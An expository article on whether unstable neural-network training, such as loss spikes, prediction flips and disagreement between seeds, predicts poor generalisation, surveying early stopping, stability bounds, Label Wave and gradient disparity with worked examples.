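# Unstable training as an early warning of generalisation failure

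## What counts as unstable training, and what counts as a failure to generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. A network generalises if it also gives good answers on examples outside that set, which is what developers want. Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but generalise badly, and developers often find this out only after paying for the whole training run.

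Training is loosely called unstable when the error jumps, predictions keep flipping, accuracy swings from one measurement to the next, or repeated runs disagree. Any of these might be an early warning that a network will fail on new data. Whether one is depends a good deal on what "unstable" and "fail" mean, since each word covers several largely unrelated things.

### How training works, and how it usually stops

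The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In a classifier, for instance, it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. At each step of training the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the update is

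new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data would take too long, so each step uses a mini-batch, a small random sample. The gradient is therefore a noisy estimate, and the loss jitters even in a perfectly healthy run.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. By changing only the seed, a developer can repeat a run with the same settings but different random choices. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of weights, losses and predictions.

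Developers usually hold back some data as a validation set, which they use to compare checkpoints, and some as a test set, which they keep for a final measurement. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on unseen data of the same kind.

Early stopping means ending training before the planned end of the run, or keeping a checkpoint from before that point. In the common version, the developer measures the model on the validation set after every epoch and sets a patience of T epochs. Under the rule given in *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), training stops after T consecutive epochs without beating the best validation score so far, and the developer keeps the checkpoint with that score. The choice of T can change which checkpoint is kept. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), a run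 with a patience of 20 stopped at epoch 70 and returned the checkpoint from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, it continued to epoch 140 and returned the checkpoint from epoch 100, which had a lower validation loss.

So the ordinary method already raises false alarms, and they can lower the final score substantially. Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and compared the test score of the checkpoint they kept with the best test score anywhere in the full run. One of their criteria for choosing a checkpoint was macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. For networks trained to full length with the standard cross-entropy loss, the checkpoint chosen by macro-F1 scored at most 17% below the best in 95% of cases. When training instead stopped after 20 epochs without improvement (a patience of 20), that figure rose to 43%. A patience of 20 is very short for runs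 that could last 20,000 epochs, and a longer one would presumably have narrowed the difference.

Early stopping helps most when some labels are wrong. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples before the mislabelled ones, so there is a good point to stop in between. On clean data with clearly separable classes, early stopping seldom improves generalisation by much.

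### Four kinds of instability

Instability in the optimisation is the kind engineers watch most closely. *K2-V2* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented language model, lists three signals: loss spikes, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the parameter norm (the overall size of the weights). A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in training loss, but "large" needs a scale, because the loss jitters anyway and its level falls as the run goes on. The engineers behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on the model's successors, compare each loss with its recent history:

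z = (current loss − recent median) ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between a recent loss and the recent median, and the constant puts it on roughly the same scale as a standard deviation. "Recent" means the last 1% of the run's length. A spike begins when z passes 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps. A harmless one-step blip and a ruinous excursion each count as one spike, so the number of spikes is a poor measure of damage. Some instability also develops too gradually to look like a spike at first. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes fast spikes, from which the loss recovers, from a slower instability that appears late in long runs.

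Predictions on training examples can be unstable even when the loss curve is smooth. This instability can be measured by counting prediction changes, which are training examples whose predicted label differs between two successive epochs. If 2,000 images go from right to wrong in one epoch and another 2,000 go from wrong to right, training accuracy stays the same, but there are at least 4,000 prediction changes. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces Label Wave, which uses this count to choose when to stop training on noisy labels, so the developer doesn't need to hold out any data.

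Accuracy can also swing between checkpoints. Total variation measures this as the average absolute change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A model that scores 60, 70, 58 and 69% at four successive checkpoints has gained nine points overall, but its total variation is 11 points. These swings don't always show in the loss. When the K2-Horizon team evaluated their 3.7-billion-parameter model 20,000 steps into a late stage of training, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by about 28 percentage points, and its score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by about 15. There was no corresponding spike in the loss. At the next checkpoint they evaluated, both scores were higher than before the drop, so abandoning the run because of it would have been a mistake.

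Finally, runs that differ only in their seed may disagree. Inconsistency is how much the outputs of models trained on the same data by the same procedure differ. It can be considerable even when average accuracy hardly varies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the fifty runs were outliers in accuracy, and they were also the only two with loss spikes, which suggests a link, though from only two runs.

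Accuracy can vary more widely in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a small reasoning test, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

Inconsistency between training runs is hard to use as an early warning for two reasons. Measuring it takes at least two runs, which at least doubles the cost of training. It also rises and falls during normal training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds quickly become more alike and then quickly diverge, after which large enough models slowly converge again. A high reading therefore means little unless we know what is normal at that point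 in training.

### Four kinds of failure

Memorisation is the textbook case of a failure to generalise. The network stores details of its training examples, and its performance on them keeps improving while the generalisation gap grows. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) produced an extreme version by fine-tuning a small language model on the same eight examples for 1,000 steps. Its loss on held-out text averaged 4.43, 75% higher than the 2.53 of a model given a normal supply of examples. This kind of failure is easy to detect with a validation set.

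*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution, or ID) but fails on data that differ in some systematic way (out-of-distribution, or OOD), so ID testing does not expose it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. In a more serious example, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia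 rate. It performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals.

In such cases the generalisation gap may be close to zero throughout training. Validation-based early stopping will then miss the failure, and a developer without OOD test data will learn of it from users. If the network swings between competing rules before settling on one, those swings might be the only sign of the failure during training.

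Test performance may also collapse late or suddenly, after the network has generalised well. The clearest example comes from work on grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits for far longer than usual. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, then fell to around 0.5 as training approached ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

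Early stopping with an ordinary patience setting could well have ended this run before the network generalised at all, because test accuracy stayed low for so long. But the setup was unusual in that it had no weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and adding some made the collapse milder. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also notes that in typical large-scale training the test curve follows the training curve closely.

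A run diverges when its loss grows without recovering or becomes numerically undefined. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes sudden gradient explosions in language-model training that waste large amounts of computing. A run can also fail less obviously. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the loss of its chemistry model jumped to a higher level and stayed there, and that the run would continue without converging unless somebody noticed.

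Divergence is a failure to optimise. A diverged network also does badly on its training data, so it may have no generalisation gap, and evidence about divergence does not automatically apply to memorisation, shortcuts or late collapse. For example, a network can reach a low training loss by memorising eight examples, without any spikes during training.

The choice of signal matters even for divergence. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports experiments in reinforcement learning, where networks learn from trial and reward. On a simulated running task, more than three quarters of the units in one network went dormant, but none of those runs triggered the divergence alarm. Fast early growth in the network's estimates of future reward predicted much better which runs would trigger it, and how soon.

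### What a useful warning needs

Counting comes first. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained thousands of image classifiers for up to 15 epochs and tried to predict from the first five which would fail. For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, failure meant finishing below 45% accuracy or diverging. The recall and precision they give for 782 test runs imply these counts:

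| | Run failed | Run ended well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 270 (caught) | 12 (false alarms) | 282 |
| No warning | 19 (missed failures) | 481 (correctly passed) | 500 |
| Total | 289 | 493 | 782 |

Recall, the share of failing runs that were flagged, was 93.4% (270 of 289). Precision, the share of warnings that were right, was 95.7% (270 of 282). The false-alarm rate, the share of good runs that were flagged, was 2.4% (12 of 493). Precision depends on how common failure is, and failure was common here because Naik and colleagues deliberately sampled many borderline configurations. They also counted a run as a failure if it ended below 45%. Such a run may never have learned its training data, so the table is probably better evidence about optimisation than about generalisation.

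Most predictors produce a score, which counts as a warning above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor in the table reached 0.993.

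A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee an early warning, because the measure ignores when the alarm goes off. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with language models, whose responses sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat endlessly. A rule that raised the alarm only at the last permitted token, too late to prevent the loop, scored almost perfectly because every looping response ran to the length limit. Their experiments used models that had finished training, but any measure that ignores timing would have the same flaw when applied to training runs.

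Lead time is the interval between a warning and the failure becoming visible in ordinary evaluation. It can be close to zero even for an accurate monitor. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model is learning. The false-alarm rate was 2.0%. In the 24 cases where both the alarm and the danger occurred, 4 alarms came early, 16 came at the same time as the danger and 4 came late. The mean lead was 0.4 training steps.

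Wang similarly tested whether a monitor based on a language model's internal activations could detect damage earlier than loss on held-out text. The monitor detected the damage in all nine comparisons but was earlier than the held-out loss in only one, by ten steps. It also raised false alarms on a healthy run that was not used to set its thresholds. Naik and colleagues made their predictions with ten epochs remaining, but by the same standard this does not count as ten epochs of lead time, because a run stuck at chance accuracy in epoch five is already visibly failing.

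A warning is also useful only if someone can act on it to change the outcome. Stopping a run that will fail saves computing time but doesn't produce a better model, and stopping one that would have recovered loses a good model, which is why Naik and colleagues want a person to review each case. Engineers can often go back to an earlier checkpoint instead. The K2-Horizon engineers saved one about every 250 steps. With checkpoints that frequent, an alarm that coincides with the failure may be early enough, because only the steps since the last healthy checkpoint are lost. Lead time is most valuable when ordinary evaluation can't detect the failure, as when a model learns a shortcut. But in that case, retraining from an old checkpoint on the same data may lead the model to the same shortcut.

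Anyone who proposes instability as an early warning is therefore making two claims. The first is that unstable runs generalise worse than stable ones often enough, and show instability early enough, for the warning to be useful. The second is that acting on the warning improves results over ordinary practice, in which a developer has a validation set, a sensible early-stopping patience and saved checkpoints. The first claim could be true and the second false if the developer could see the same problem just as early in the validation loss. Testing the second claim requires comparing a developer who acts on instability with one who follows ordinary practice, giving both the same computing budget and evaluating their final models on the same unseen data.

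## Why would instability predict poor generalisation?

Mathematicians have linked stability to generalisation since the 1970s, but their theorems concern stability to changes in the training data. A training method is stable in this sense if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model. A model trained this way therefore cannot get a good training score by memorising individual examples.

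### Sensitivity to one training example

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gave the definition of stability that most later work uses. A training method has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the model's loss on any input by at most β.

If swapping one training example changes a model's loss by at most ε, the average gap between test and training loss is also at most ε. Suppose a model is trained without z, a fresh example from the same source as its training set. Its loss on z is, on average, the test loss. A second model is then trained on the same set, but with z in place of one of the examples. For this model, z is no different in kind from the other training examples, so its loss on z is, on average, the training loss. The average generalisation gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses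 on z, which is at most ε because their training sets differ by one example.

A lookup table is the extreme case because it gives perfect answers on the examples it stores and guesses on everything else. Adding an example z to the table turns a guess on z into a perfect answer, so the table's sensitivity to z equals its generalisation gap.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that average stability exactly equals the expected generalisation gap. So if swapping a training example changes the loss on that example a lot on average, the expected gap is large. But measuring average stability directly requires retraining the network many times, and a validation set can estimate the gap with far less computation. Uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets and inputs, so poor uniform stability does not imply a large gap.

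Bousquet and Elisseeff also gave a limit for a single training set of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

where M is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, a β of 0.0001 limits the gap to about 0.06. A β of 0.01 gives a limit of about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The method therefore has to be extremely stable, with β shrinking in proportion to 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that methods which simply minimise the training error are not stable in this sense, and a large network that fits its data almost perfectly comes close to doing that.

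None of this depends on the shape of the loss curve. A model can memorise its training data without loss spikes, and a run with a very jittery loss could produce much the same model no matter which training example someone replaced.

There is still a route from the training process to this kind of stability, which Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out. They considered two runs with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. Both start from the same weights, and each step uses one randomly chosen example. At most steps the two runs draw the same example. With probability 1/n they draw the one that differs, which can push their weights apart by up to 2ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the largest possible size of the gradient. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the learning rate is small enough, the shared steps never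 widen the distance, and

stability ≤ (2L² ÷ n) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

A neural network's loss is not convex, so a shared step can also increase an existing distance. The limit for this case assumes that learning rates shrink over time, and it too grows with the number of steps.

Large gradients and large steps loosen these limits, and engineers also watch for large gradients around loss spikes. Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient, which lowers L and tightens the limits. This connects unstable optimisation to generalisation only weakly, because a looser limit allows a larger gap but does not cause one.

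Hardt and colleagues also trained such pairs of networks on three image datasets and a collection of text. The generalisation gap often rose with the distance between the paired networks' weights, and halving the learning rate typically cut the gap roughly in half. But the distance grew much more slowly than the theory allowed, so the theory's limits on it were very pessimistic.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

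Changing the data is only one way to get a different model. Changing the seed is another, and Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, put both into one bound. They compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when the two match. Their bound applies to a training procedure, meaning the whole recipe of architecture, learning rate, training length and so on:

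average generalisation gap ≤ 2γ√((C + S) × I ÷ n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C, inconsistency | Average KL divergence between the predictions of two models trained on the same data with different random choices |
| S, instability | Average KL divergence between the mean prediction of models trained on one dataset and the mean prediction of models trained on another |
| I, mutual information | How much the final weights reveal about the training data |
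| n | Number of training examples |
| γ | How strongly the loss can react to a change in the predicted probabilities |

"Instability" has a narrow meaning here. Averaging over many models removes most of the effect of the seed, so S captures mainly the effect of changing the data. This simple form of the bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1 and holds when I is at most nγ²(C + S).

More randomness in training raises C and lowers I. Without any randomness, the same data always lead to the same weights, so C is zero, but the weights may reveal a great deal about the data, which would make I large. Randomness spreads the possible final weights over a wider range. Two runs on the same data then disagree more, so C rises. Any particular set of weights also becomes weaker evidence about which data produced it, so I falls.

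A procedure whose runs disagree more can therefore have the better bound. As an invented example, suppose n is 50,000 and γ is 1. If C + S is 0.1 and I is 1,000, the bound is about 0.089. If extra randomness doubles C + S to 0.2 but cuts I to 400, the bound falls to 0.080. Estimating I for a real network would take far too much computing. C and S are much easier to estimate, even without labelled data.

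Johnson and Zhang therefore tested whether C + S predicts the gap without I. For each procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained eight models on each of four separate training sets of only 4,000 images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained four models on each of four sets of 120,000 images.

They began by varying only the learning rate and the length of training. The learning rate stayed constant within each run, and the final model used a running average of the weights from recent steps. C + S and the gap rose together on all three datasets. In some of the CIFAR runs, the gap peaked and then shrank late in training, and C + S fell too.

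Without the averaging, C + S predicted the gap only among runs that shared a learning rate. At a constant learning rate the weights never settle, because each new mini-batch moves them. A larger rate makes these movements bigger, which raises C while leaving S almost unchanged. If two procedures had the same gap, the one with the larger learning rate would therefore still have the higher C + S.

This matters because developers often compare runs with different learning rates to find the best rate. An alarm based on disagreement would tend to flag the runs with the largest rates, whether or not they generalise worse. The same problem can arise within a single run, since many training schedules lower the learning rate over time. A fall in disagreement between two checkpoints might only reflect smaller steps.

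On CIFAR-10, C + S predicted the generalisation gap across different architectures, batch sizes, learning rates and schedules, as long as each training procedure either ended with a learning rate close to zero or used averaged weights. A developer can meet this condition before the end of a run by averaging weights, as Johnson and Zhang did for models saved partway through a falling learning-rate schedule.

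Under the same condition, C alone predicted the gap almost as well as C + S. C is easier to measure because it needs only one training set, and this allowed Johnson and Zhang to work with mostly full-size datasets. They tested ten combinations of dataset, network and training method, on images and text. In each, they used inconsistency to predict the gap of a model left out of the fit. The average error ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, on a scale where values near 1 are very poor. For two measures of sharpness, which describe how steeply the training loss rises around the final weights, the errors ranged from 0.21 to 1.00. Sharpness did better when they calculated it on labelled held-out data, but it beat inconsistency in only two of the ten combinations.

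These are good results, though some combinations had only 16 models. Some of the models came from a training method that directly penalises inconsistency, so the correlation may partly reflect that method's other effects.

The evidence is weakest for the start of training, when a warning would save the most computing. Just after initialisation, models with different seeds disagree because their starting weights differ, although the generalisation gap is still zero. Johnson and Zhang expected similar effects early in training and left out models whose training loss was still high.

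The gap can also grow while the model improves. When Johnson and Zhang trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet for longer and longer, inconsistency rose along with the gap, but test error fell for most of that time. The network was improving on new images, but by less than on its training images. Stopping as soon as inconsistency began to rise would have left a worse model.

### Tracking sensitivity during a run

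Repeated runs are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate sensitivity from one run while it is still going. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, proposes a "stability certificate" for this. The idea again involves two runs with the same random choices and one differing example, but it compares the runs by their predictions, which is what "function-space" means here. The certificate is an upper limit on how far apart the predictions can be after t steps. It starts at zero and follows the rule

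Cert(t+1) = a(t) × Cert(t) + b(t)

Here b(t) is the new difference that the swapped example introduces at step t, and a(t) is the factor by which that step multiplies the difference already there. Small changes in a(t) can greatly change the certificate. If b(t) is always 0.001 and a(t) is always 0.99, the certificate levels off at 0.1. After 1,000 steps, it reaches 1 if a(t) is always 1, and about 2,100 if a(t) is always 1.01.

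In principle, a developer could estimate both terms without a second run, using the derivative of the update step for a(t) and a single example's contribution to the update for b(t). If the certificate stays small, the average gap must also be small.

The experiments are much weaker than the idea. Katende trained no deep networks, only linear models on artificial data with 256 examples and 512 input variables, and averaged the results over five seeds. Despite the name, the experiments calculated the certificate from differences in weights. These were the results for gradient descent at its smallest and largest learning rates, and for Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight:

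| Run | Final certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.4 | 0.0448 | 0.0605 | −0.004 |
| Adam | 28.3 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The test error of gradient descent barely changed when the certificate rose eightfold. Katende reports that larger certificates tended to go with larger test errors across all the runs, even when measured early, but the large contrast in test error comes from Adam. Subtracting the generalisation gap from the test error gives the training error, which shows that the Adam runs were also the only ones in the table that fitted their training data. The training error would therefore have distinguished the Adam runs from the others without extra computation.

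Katende also shuffled the training labels, which normally forces a model to memorise. The certificate fell slightly, from 0.022 to 0.018, and the test error stayed the same. Since the model did as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the data probably contained very little to learn. So the certificate has not yet been properly tested as a warning of memorisation.

An earlier paper, *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), did use deep networks. It splits the final generalisation gap into the amounts that each update adds. Its bound on the gap gives more weight to a fall in training loss when gradients vary widely between individual examples. In tests on CIFAR-10, the bound's main term followed the gap's general trend during training and rose with the number of wrong labels.

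A loss spike would not necessarily raise this term. The rise in loss counts negatively and the recovery counts positively, so the two could largely cancel. The bound also requires a small learning rate and assumes that gradients on new data are not much larger than those on the training data. Fu and colleagues found that this assumption fails under extreme overfitting, which is when a developer would most want a warning. Their networks also had smaller gaps at larger learning rates, the opposite of what Hardt and colleagues had found.

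Other bounds use the shape of the whole trajectory. According to Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, most of them have roughly this form:

largest gap along the trajectory ≲ √((complexity of the trajectory + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ)) ÷ n)

where ζ is the probability that the bound fails. One measure of complexity links the saved points of the trajectory into the shortest possible tree and adds up the lengths of the branches, each raised to a chosen power. Points that cluster together give a small total, and points that spread widely give a large one. This is probably the closest that theory comes to the intuition that a wandering run generalises worse.

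But the complexity of the trajectory is only one term in the bounds. Another is the trajectory's dependence on the data, which Leroux and colleagues explain is intractable for practical optimisers. The newest bounds replace it with an assumption about how much the trajectory would change if some of the training examples changed. This too depends on runs on other datasets, so it can't be determined from a single trajectory.

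### From a bound to a warning

Nearly all of these results are upper bounds, so a small bound guarantees a small gap, but a large bound allows a gap of any size below it. Katende proves that some models fit their training data perfectly, predict new data well and still have a large certificate. Swapping one training example changes these models' predictions a good deal, but mostly on inputs that rarely occur. A rule that stopped every run with a large certificate would raise false alarms on such models.

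An accurate measurement of stability on one dataset cannot by itself bound the average gap, because the theorems average over all the datasets a developer might have drawn. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by calculating how far the result could move if several training examples changed at once. In experiments that go up to training the final classification layer of a large language model, its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other computed bounds that come with a guarantee. The main guarantee still applies to the average gap over possible datasets, not to the particular model the developer has just trained.

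The theory also assumes that test data come from the same source as the training data, so none of these bounds covers shortcuts like the hospital's metal token. Runs that all learn the same shortcut may agree closely.

If two training procedures both end with little randomness, and one has clearly lower inconsistency, that one will probably have the smaller generalisation gap. Johnson and Zhang therefore describe their measure as relative. Their results do not establish a level of inconsistency above which a single run is likely to fail.

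## Can fluctuations on the training data show when a model starts to memorise?

A validation set uses up data that could have gone into training, and it is less reliable if some of its labels are wrong. Comparing repeated runs avoids these problems but takes a lot of computation. A signal from a single run's behaviour on its training data would require neither a validation set nor repeated runs.

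Most research on such signals uses label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set. A network usually has to memorise a wrong label to fit it, so researchers can change some labels on purpose to see when memorisation happens. In the simplest version, symmetric noise, the wrong labels are random and favour no class.

### Forgetting events

Much of this work goes back to *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), which defines a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly classified to misclassified. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it again. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers checked each one only when it came up in a mini-batch, which makes their counts lower bounds on the number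 of forgetting events.

Toneva and colleagues found that about 92% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset were unforgettable in all five runs, but only 31% of the CIFAR-10 photographs were. The number of forgetting events per example correlated at 0.89 between seeds, so forgetting depends mostly on the example rather than the run. When they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten examples were mislabelled, and no mislabelled example was unforgettable. Presumably the network keeps forgetting a wrong label because updates on similar, correctly labelled pictures move its prediction back towards the correct label.

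Correctly labelled pictures with unusual features also had many forgetting events. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of forgetting events cannot separate mislabelled examples from rare or complex ones. Its alternative is to train a network on one part of the data, fine-tune it on another, and record how soon it forgets each example from the first part. Networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and seemingly rare ones more slowly. This method could help clean a dataset, but it requires a second round of training, so its results come too late to warn about the first.

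### Counting flips with Label Wave

Label Wave, the method from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, follows the total number of prediction changes instead of the history of each example. Its inventors, Yuan, Feng and Liu, give this procedure:

1. After each epoch, count the prediction changes since the epoch before.
2. Average the last k counts to smooth out random jumps.
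3. If the average is the lowest so far, save the checkpoint.
4. When the average has failed to reach a new low p times in a row, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

The count includes forgetting events, but also newly learned examples and switches from one wrong label to another.

Suppose a training set has ten examples, and the counts from epoch 2 onwards are 5, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 3:

| Epoch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
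|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Average of last two | – | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average of last three | – | – | 3.3 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 |

With k = 2 and p = 2, the lowest average is at epoch 4 and the next two are higher, so training stops after epoch 6 and the developer gets the checkpoint from epoch 4. With k = 3, the lowest average is at epoch 5, so more smoothing can result in a later checkpoint. But in a test by Yuan and colleagues, smoothing with k = 3 strengthened the correlation between the count and test accuracy from −0.86 to −0.96.

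The fall from 6 to 3 at the end of the example also happens in real runs. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and divided training into three stages. In the first stage, the network learns simple patterns that many examples share, and both the number of flips and the test error fall.

The network then starts to fit the mislabelled examples, in a stage they call "learning confusing patterns". Changing the weights to fit a cat labelled "truck" can also change the predictions for correctly labelled cats. More than half of the correctly labelled training examples no longer had a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row. Flips and test error therefore rise together.

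In the last stage, memorisation, the network fits the label of each example. Flips become less frequent again, but the test error stays high. Yuan and colleagues leave open what causes the change from the second stage to the third.

A low count can therefore mean that a network generalises well or that it has finished memorising. A developer who starts counting late in a run could easily mistake one for the other.

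Researchers have also used the middle-stage drop in training accuracy as a signal in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *FedEFC* (2025) averages the shared model's accuracy on each device's noisy training data and uses a sudden drop to choose a stopping point.

Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave with several kinds of network, noise levels from 10% to 80%, real labelling mistakes and a collection of news articles. On average, the checkpoint it chose was within one percentage point of the best test accuracy in the run. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the chosen checkpoint reached 81.61%, and the best in the run was 81.76%. Choosing the checkpoint with held-out data gave lower accuracy, from 80.29% with 5% of the data held out to 77.38% with 30% held out.

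Part of that gain comes from training on more data. Label Wave lets a developer train on all the data, while holding out 30% leaves only 70% for training. Yuan and colleagues also calculated both signals on subsets of the same size, and the flips still ranked checkpoints more accurately than held-out accuracy did. So the signal itself seems to have helped in their setting, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

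### When memorising does no harm

Label Wave does not apply when there is very little or no label noise. The network may then never go through the confusing middle stage, so the number of flips has no useful minimum. Yuan and colleagues note that test error often keeps falling in such cases.

The same can happen with a lot of noise. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. The test set contained only cats and dogs. In smaller or shallower networks, test error eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. Stopping larger, deeper convolutional networks at the first sign of memorisation would have been too early, because they reached their best test error after fitting every random label, and it barely worsened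 afterwards.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out exactly when this happens in a kernel method, a simpler learner that makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. One part of the kernel learns the rule shared by the correct labels, and another provides the capacity to fit individual labels. Test error depends on the balance between the two parts. On one side of a boundary, it reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises, while on the other it falls until the end but finishes higher than it could have. Exactly at the boundary, fitting every label gives the lowest test error of any kernel they considered at any point in training. The calculation does not explain how large networks come to behave similarly.

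A developer can't tell from a count of flips whether the memorisation is harmful. They need some other reason to expect harm, such as experience with networks of the same size on similar data.

### Disagreement between mini-batches

A network can also show signs of memorisation in its gradients. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, start from a simple comparison. Take two mini-batches, A and B, from the training set. Update the network once on A and measure its loss on B. Then go back, update it on B instead, and measure the loss on B again. The difference is what they call the generalisation penalty:

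penalty = loss on B after a step on A − loss on B after a step on B

If what the network learns from batch A also holds for batch B, the penalty is small. If the penalty stays large over many steps, the network is probably learning details specific to each batch.

Measuring the penalty directly would require extra trial updates. Forouzesh and Thiran therefore derived an upper bound on it. Under their assumptions, and with a constant learning rate, the part of the bound that changes during training is the distance between the two gradients, which they call gradient disparity:

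gradient disparity = ‖gradient on A − gradient on B‖

In practice, they averaged the distance between gradients over all pairs among five mini-batches. They rescaled the losses first because gradients usually shrink during training, which would shrink the distance too.

They tested two stopping rules. One stops training once the disparity has risen five times in total, and the other waits for rises in five consecutive epochs. Their medical test used MRNet, a small collection of knee MRI scans, with three diagnostic tasks. The comparison was five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, and validates each on the remaining fifth. These were the ROC-AUC scores on test data, in per cent:

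| Task | Cross-validation, five rises | Disparity, five rises | Cross-validation, five in a row | Disparity, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 71.0 | 72.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Ligament (ACL) tear | 79.8 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Meniscus tear | 73.5 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 73.8 |

Disparity did better every time, but by no more than 2.2 points, and the difference for abnormalities under the first rule was well within the variation between runs. The choice of stopping rule mattered far more than the choice of signal, since switching rules changed the abnormality score by more than 15 points.

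The results with noisy labels vary. In one experiment on MNIST with half the labels random, test error was 16.7% when disparity was used to decide when to stop training, 17.9% with cross-validation and 25.7% without early stopping. In another experiment, which used the full MNIST training set, disparity and ten-fold cross-validation both reached about 97.3% accuracy. Several of the other tests used very small training sets, one with only 256 images.

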